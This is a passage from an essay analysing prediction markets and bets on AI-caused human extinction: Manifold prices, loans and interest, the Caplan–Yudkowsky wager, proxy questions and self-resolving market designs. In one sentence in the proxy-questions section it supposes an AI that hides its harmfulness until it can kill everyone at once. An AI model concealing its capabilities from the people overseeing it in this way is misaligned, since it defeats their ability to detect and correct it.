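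The same survey took the nearly identical prices for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 to mean that forecasters see little danger after 2060. But combined with Yudkowsky's 13%, these prices would imply that practically all of the risk up to 2150 falls before 2030, which few people can believe. More likely, different people traded on each question and nobody had a reason to make the answers consistent.

Thin trading can produce contradictions even where winners will be around to collect. In a series of markets that Scrooge McDuck set up on AI disasters before 2029, the market for at least 10,000 deaths stood at 56%, above the 55% for at least 1,000 deaths. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

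Metaculus has similar trouble without any trading. Jack once defended a 14% extinction price by multiplying several of its forecasts:

- a 50% chance of a weak form of general AI by the beginning of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years after that
- a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%
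- a 40% chance that a collapse of that size ends in extinction

The product is 3.6%, and jack thought the true figure would be much higher because these events tend to occur together. Yet the Metaculus forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was then 1.4%. The steps don't fit together exactly, as he acknowledged, since a bad transition need not kill anyone. Still, forecasters who answer one question at a time evidently don't check that their answers are consistent.

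### Who cites the prices

Few people cite Manifold's extinction prices, and the known examples come from forums and specialist blogs. News coverage of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, cites estimates from named people instead. The subject became mainstream in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared this with estimates from Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (up to 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (25%). It quoted no market prices, although Dillard's market had been at 14% in June.

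Critics of these numbers also start from individuals' estimates. Wright (2026) quotes Hubinger and Amodei in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, and Harford (2026) asks in *The problem with P(doom)* why one shouldn't "just make up a number". A market price combines many people's judgments, but an extinction market doesn't resolve that complaint because it doesn't reward good judgments.

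Markets do have one advantage over quotations because their questions are written down. Axios reported Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute repeated it as a 25% chance of human extinction, which is a much narrower claim. Anyone who cites Dillard's market can at least link to the wording, although "wipe out" is vague.

People who do cite Manifold draw different conclusions from it. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* uses 13% to argue that high estimates need special justification. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains the missing payout before it lists the prices, and concludes that the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest forecast it found, Metaculus's 2% for near-extinction. The PlayMoney adviser presents 30% as plainly absurd and attributes it to the cost of locking up capital, without mentioning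 that YES holders can't collect. Manifold itself used the 2030 market as an example in its 2023 post about an open letter on AI risk, and discussed the payout problem only after a reader objected.

Readers have often had to add the caveat that an extinction market cannot pay out. In 2026 the forecasting newsletter *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposed putting large sums behind questions about AI on Polymarket. A commenter asked why anyone would expect a market to be informative if one outcome kills all the traders and destroys money. The commenter had seen people explain their bets against AI extinction as "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

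## Loans, proxy questions and other proposed repairs

Extinction markets have two defects. Traders wait decades for a payout, and only NO holders can ever collect one. Loans and interest make the wait less costly. Bets paid in advance, proxy questions and self-resolving markets are meant to let people who think the risk is high collect a reward while they are still alive.

### Getting mana back before 2100

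The return of 0.2% a year on NO in Dillard's market assumes that the trader's mana is stuck until 2100. Manifold frees some of it by lending traders their stakes back. As of January 2026, it lent 1% a day of the part of the stake it hadn't yet lent, without interest, and the trader repaid the total when the market resolved. On a Ṁ100 bet, the loan totals Ṁ1 after one day, about Ṁ63 after 100 days and about Ṁ97 after a year. Commenters on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026), a post by the user EvanDaniel, recalled an earlier rate of 4% a day, which Manifold later cut to 1.5% and then to 1%.

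Another user, brod, argued in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* that loans can't fully make up for the wait. Suppose a trader bets Ṁ100 on a fair coin at even odds, the bet resolves in a week, and the trader values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The delay lowers the bet's expected value from zero to −Ṁ6.8. Loans raise it only to −Ṁ6.6, because the trader gets just Ṁ7 or so back during the week. If Manifold paid interest of 1% a day instead of offering loans, the expected value would be −Ṁ0.07.

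Loans help more in extinction markets than a one-week bet suggests. A week is too short for loans to return most of the stake, and a trader who discounts by 1% a day values mana a year away at under 3% of its face value. Suppose instead that the trader wants a return of 3.1% a year, the lowest of Gebele and Matthes' estimates, and makes a fair Ṁ100 bet that pays out in 2100. Without loans, the wait costs about Ṁ89 in present value. With loans, it costs less than Ṁ1, because the trader gets nearly all of the stake back within a year or so and repays it 73 years later.

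That assumes unlimited loans, which Manifold doesn't offer. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced margin loans, which traders can take at any time, and set new limits. Total loans can't exceed a user's net worth, new loans can't exceed 10% of net worth a day, and loans on any one market can't exceed 5%. Margin loans cost 0.03% a day, or 11.57% a year by one commenter's calculation, and Manifold soon restricted them to subscribers. At that rate, a trader who borrowed to hold a NO share that earns 0.2% would lose money.

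The free daily loans also count toward the limit on total borrowing. A loan against a bet on 2100 uses up part of that limit for 73 years, compared with a month for a bet on next month's news. As one user pointed out, this pushes people toward short-term markets unless their positions also earn interest.

Manifold briefly paid 5% a year on open positions. It withdrew the payments because users were creating fake markets to collect them, and because it thought spending the same amount of new mana on something else would excite users more. Manifold had some reason to expect the fake markets. Under EvanDaniel's follow-up post, *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a user had already announced a plan to open a long-term market called "resolves YES" and use it as a piggy bank. Kalshi and Polymarket also pay interest on positions, and Polymarket has paid 4% a year on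 some long-dated political markets since September 2025. But those sites hold real deposits that can earn interest, whereas Manifold has to create the mana.

EvanDaniel replied to brod that loans and interest serve different purposes. Interest compensates traders for waiting, while loans give them more to bet with and a reason to visit every day. A commenter, Ziddletwix, went further and argued that years without feedback and uncertainty about whether Manifold will still exist in 2029 are bigger obstacles to long-term prediction than returns. This argument is strong for a market that closes in 2100.

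### Why cheaper waiting doesn't help YES

Loans reduce the mana tied up in a bet on either side, but they don't increase what YES pays. A pessimist who puts Ṁ100 into YES has about Ṁ97 of it back as a loan after a year. If humanity survives, the shares expire worthless and the pessimist has to repay the loan. If humanity dies out, the loan is never repaid, but the pessimist has only had the use of their own stake. An optimist who puts Ṁ100 into NO gets the same loan and also collects Ṁ116 in 2100 if humanity survives.

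Better loans would therefore lower the price of extinction without making it more accurate. With unlimited free loans, a trader who is certain of survival and wants a 3.1% annual return would pay about Ṁ0.93 for a NO share instead of Ṁ0.11. That trader could profitably push the price of extinction down to 7%, and pessimists would have no similar incentive to push it back up.

Interest has the same weakness. YES holders receive it while they are alive, but NO holders earn the same rate, so it rewards holding shares on either side.

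### Bets paid in advance

In a bet on extinction, the optimist can pay first so that the pessimist can spend the money before any extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI-caused extinction fanciful, made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Under the terms published by Caplan (2017), he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date.

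Let *p* be the chance that the world ends in time, and *r* the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate at which Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow. After 13 years the $100 is worth 100 × (1 + *r*)^13, and he expects to repay 200 × (1 − *p*). The bet is therefore a good deal for him if

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to destroy humanity, $250 in return for a later $500, adjusted for inflation. The table rounds the bet's length up to four years.

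| Real rate on an ordinary loan | Risk that justifies the 2017 bet | Risk that justifies the 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | Any | 27% |

The 2017 bet reveals little unless one knows what interest rate Yudkowsky would have paid to borrow elsewhere. If he could have borrowed at 5.5%, an ordinary loan would have cost the same, so even someone with no fear of AI could have accepted the bet. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan. Caplan's side reveals no more, since anyone who would otherwise earn 2% should be happy to take that side if they put the risk of extinction below 35%.

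Yudkowsky also warned that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. He had just lost two large bets and Caplan had never lost one, so Yudkowsky wanted to exploit their records by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. Colbourn's bet is better evidence of pessimism, because he is in effect borrowing at a real rate of about 19% a year, which few people would do for $250 if they expected to repay it.

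Caplan also risks not being repaid. One commenter thought the most important question was whether both parties or their estates would remember to settle in 2030. If Caplan sees a 10% chance that Yudkowsky won't pay, his expected return falls from 5.5% to about 4.6%. The problem gets worse with larger sums, because the surer a borrower is that the world will end, the less reason they have to save for the repayment instead of spending the money.

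This is also why Manifold can't easily turn such bets into a market. In Manifold's terms, Caplan bought 200 NO shares at $0.50 each, and Yudkowsky could spend the money immediately. A prediction market normally holds both sides' stakes until the question resolves, so it can pay the winner. A site that let pessimists spend the optimists' stakes would have to trust thousands of strangers to repay the money decades later, and if it required collateral, the pessimists would have nothing extra to spend.

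### Questions that living people can settle

Proxy questions can pay out because they ask about something that people will be around to check. Their prices are useful for estimating extinction risk only if the answer is linked to extinction in a known way.

Scrooge McDuck's markets on AI death tolls before 2029 rely on a pattern from other disasters. Deaths in plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. If AI disasters did too, the prices of small ones would imply a price for extinction. For example, if traders gave a 50% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 5% chance of at least a million, each thousandfold increase would divide the chance by ten, and the chance of eight billion deaths would be about 0.25%. The actual prices don't fall as the death toll rises, since 10,000 deaths was priced above 1,000.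 A bigger problem is that many people who fear extinction expect an AI to do little visible harm until it can kill everyone at once. If they are right, the chance of extinction can't be estimated from the number of small disasters.

Kendiukhov created markets that use Yudkowsky as a warning signal, on whether he will say he is more than 50% sure, or more than 90% sure, that AI will kill everyone within a year. YES holders would be paid after the statement and, if he was right, would have up to a year to use their mana. This only works if Yudkowsky would see the danger in time, and the price also reflects how readily he makes such statements.

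Surveys draw on more people. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* asks whether the median answer in the next large survey of AI researchers will be above 5%. The market stood at 64% with 29 traders. A trading bot bet NO, pointing out that the median had been exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023 despite great advances in AI, while the mean fell from about 14% to 9%. The bot's explanation was that people write 5% when they mean "small but not negligible". If so, opinions about the risk could change a lot before the median moved. It is also unclear which survey counts as the next, because the question refers to the 2022 survey and the researchers have since run others. Even a clear answer would show only what researchers say, so the link to extinction depends on how good their judgment is.

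In Isaac King's Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100*, experts in 2100 will judge what risk people should have estimated in 2023. A commenter expected enormous hindsight bias, but someone replied that people have managed to estimate the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without it.

Even perfect experts wouldn't solve the problem, though, because they can only answer in a world that survived. Suppose the true risk is either 10% or 60%, and in 2023 both look equally likely. The right estimate is then 35%. But humanity survives in 90% of the first kind of world and only 40% of the second, so a poll in 2100 is more than twice as likely to happen in the safer one. If the experts always work out the true figure, their average answer will be

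(0.9 × 10% + 0.4 × 60%) / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 25%

Traders who want to be paid should therefore set the price at 25%, ten points too low.

Joshua created Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* to avoid tying up traders' mana until 2060. He let people trade for about a week on explanations of how humanity might survive, then resolved every answer N/A, which returned everyone's mana. If people are still around in 2060, he or another moderator will undo the cancellation, restore the trades and have experts grade each answer. One trader objected that this attaches no consequences to bad answers, whereas people in an ordinary market gain and lose as prices move with the news. Another thought loans already solved the problem, since at the rate then in effect traders would get back all but about 9% of a stake within two months. Martin Randall replied that the limit on total borrowing prevented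 this. Joshua called the market a weird experiment and wasn't sure it had produced much insight. Because it assumes survival, it can show which explanations people favor but not how likely they think extinction is.

Chow and colleagues use a price that already exists, the real interest rate. In the standard model,

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance that they will die, *g* is expected economic growth, and σ reflects how much they care about keeping their consumption steady. An AI boom would raise *r* just as the prospect of extinction would, because people who expect to be very rich also have little reason to save. At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues conclude that either investors expected neither outcome within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong.

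A high real rate could mean that investors expect either extinction or abundance. A low rate is evidence against both, but only if the risk in question is large and near. Dillard's 14% by 2100, spread evenly, is a risk of about 0.2% a year and would add about 0.2 percentage points to the real rate, which would be practically impossible to separate from the effects of an aging population or changes in expected growth. If investors believed there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the rate would rise by about 7 points, which would be hard to miss. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on the link between existential risk and real rates, so they relied on how individuals respond to the prospect of an early death. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

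### Markets that pay out without an answer

A self-resolving market pays people according to a later forecast, so it never has to find out whether humanity went extinct. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a version that works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each of them sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability.
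2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last forecast becomes the reference, which takes the place of the true answer.
4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone before them gets paid for how much they improved on the previous forecast, as measured against the reference.

The payment uses cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one probability forecast matches another. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, the new one is *q* and the reference is *R*, the forecaster receives

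*R* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *R*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

Suppose someone raises the forecast of extinction from 10% to 20%. The payment is about 0.13 if the last forecaster says 30%, and about −0.04 if the last forecaster goes back to 10%. The payment is highest when the person's forecast, *q*, equals the last forecast, *R*, so people do best by reporting what they expect the last forecast to be.

This should also be what they honestly believe. The last forecaster will know everything the earlier forecasts revealed and more, and a rational person who expected that extra information to raise their estimate would already have raised it. Forecasters still have some incentive to exaggerate, because confident forecasts that agree pay more than uncertain ones that agree. The flat fees dilute the effect of an exaggeration by ensuring that several people with independent information come between any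 paid forecaster and the reference. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

This is attractive for extinction questions because the market could pay everyone within weeks. But the proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, have independent pieces of information and would all agree if they pooled that information. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda for a related kind of market, questions the last assumption and concludes that the design does not generally reward truthful reports when people start from different worldviews. People who disagree about AI risk often seem to start from different worldviews. The superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament remained far apart after debating the question. Suppose half of all forecasters will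 say 1% whatever they read and the other half will say 40%. To maximize their payment, a forecaster should then report about 20%, a number that neither group believes and that mainly reflects the sizes of the two groups.

The proof also assumes that forecasters don't care what the market concludes. In extinction markets some clearly do, as the large YES holders on Manifold showed. If 10 out of 100 forecasters want to raise the alarm regardless of what they are paid, there is a 10% chance that one of them comes last and sets everyone's payment. That is much better than paying traders according to the final market price, which one rich user could push anywhere. But if people can open several accounts, a manipulator can appear in the sequence many times. *Carroll Mechanisms* points out that this also undermines the flat fees, since the last few trades may all come from one person.

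A catastrophe without warning is a harder problem. Later forecasts are a good stand-in for the truth only if later forecasters know more. They may if evidence builds up gradually, for example about how fast AI improves or how far the leading system is ahead of its rivals. But if the first clear evidence comes when it is too late to act, the last forecaster knows little more than the first, and the market just pays people for agreeing with each other. Running the market for longer would let in more evidence, but people would again have to wait a long time to be paid, and they would be paid only if the catastrophe hadn't happened by then.

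Self-resolving markets have some experimental support. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, compared them with ordinary markets in a laboratory and found that people could trade in much the same way in both. He suggests that traders may simply take the question at face value. But laboratory subjects have no stake in how worried the public is about AI. Srinivasan and colleagues describe earlier experiments with related payment schemes as having mixed results, and call for their own design to be tested on questions that include long-term forecasts.

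Their co-author Yiling Chen has since worked on a design that relies less on what other people believe. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes that traders submit evidence along with their bets. Once the market has collected a set number of items, it picks an answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. This suits the paper's main example, comparing two language models on a task, because each item is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. Arguments about extinction can't be scored this way because people disagree about whether they support YES, and counting them would favor whichever side submitted more. The proposal, which is so far only theoretical, also uses a language model as the default judge of the evidence, which is awkward when the question is whether AI will cause human extinction.
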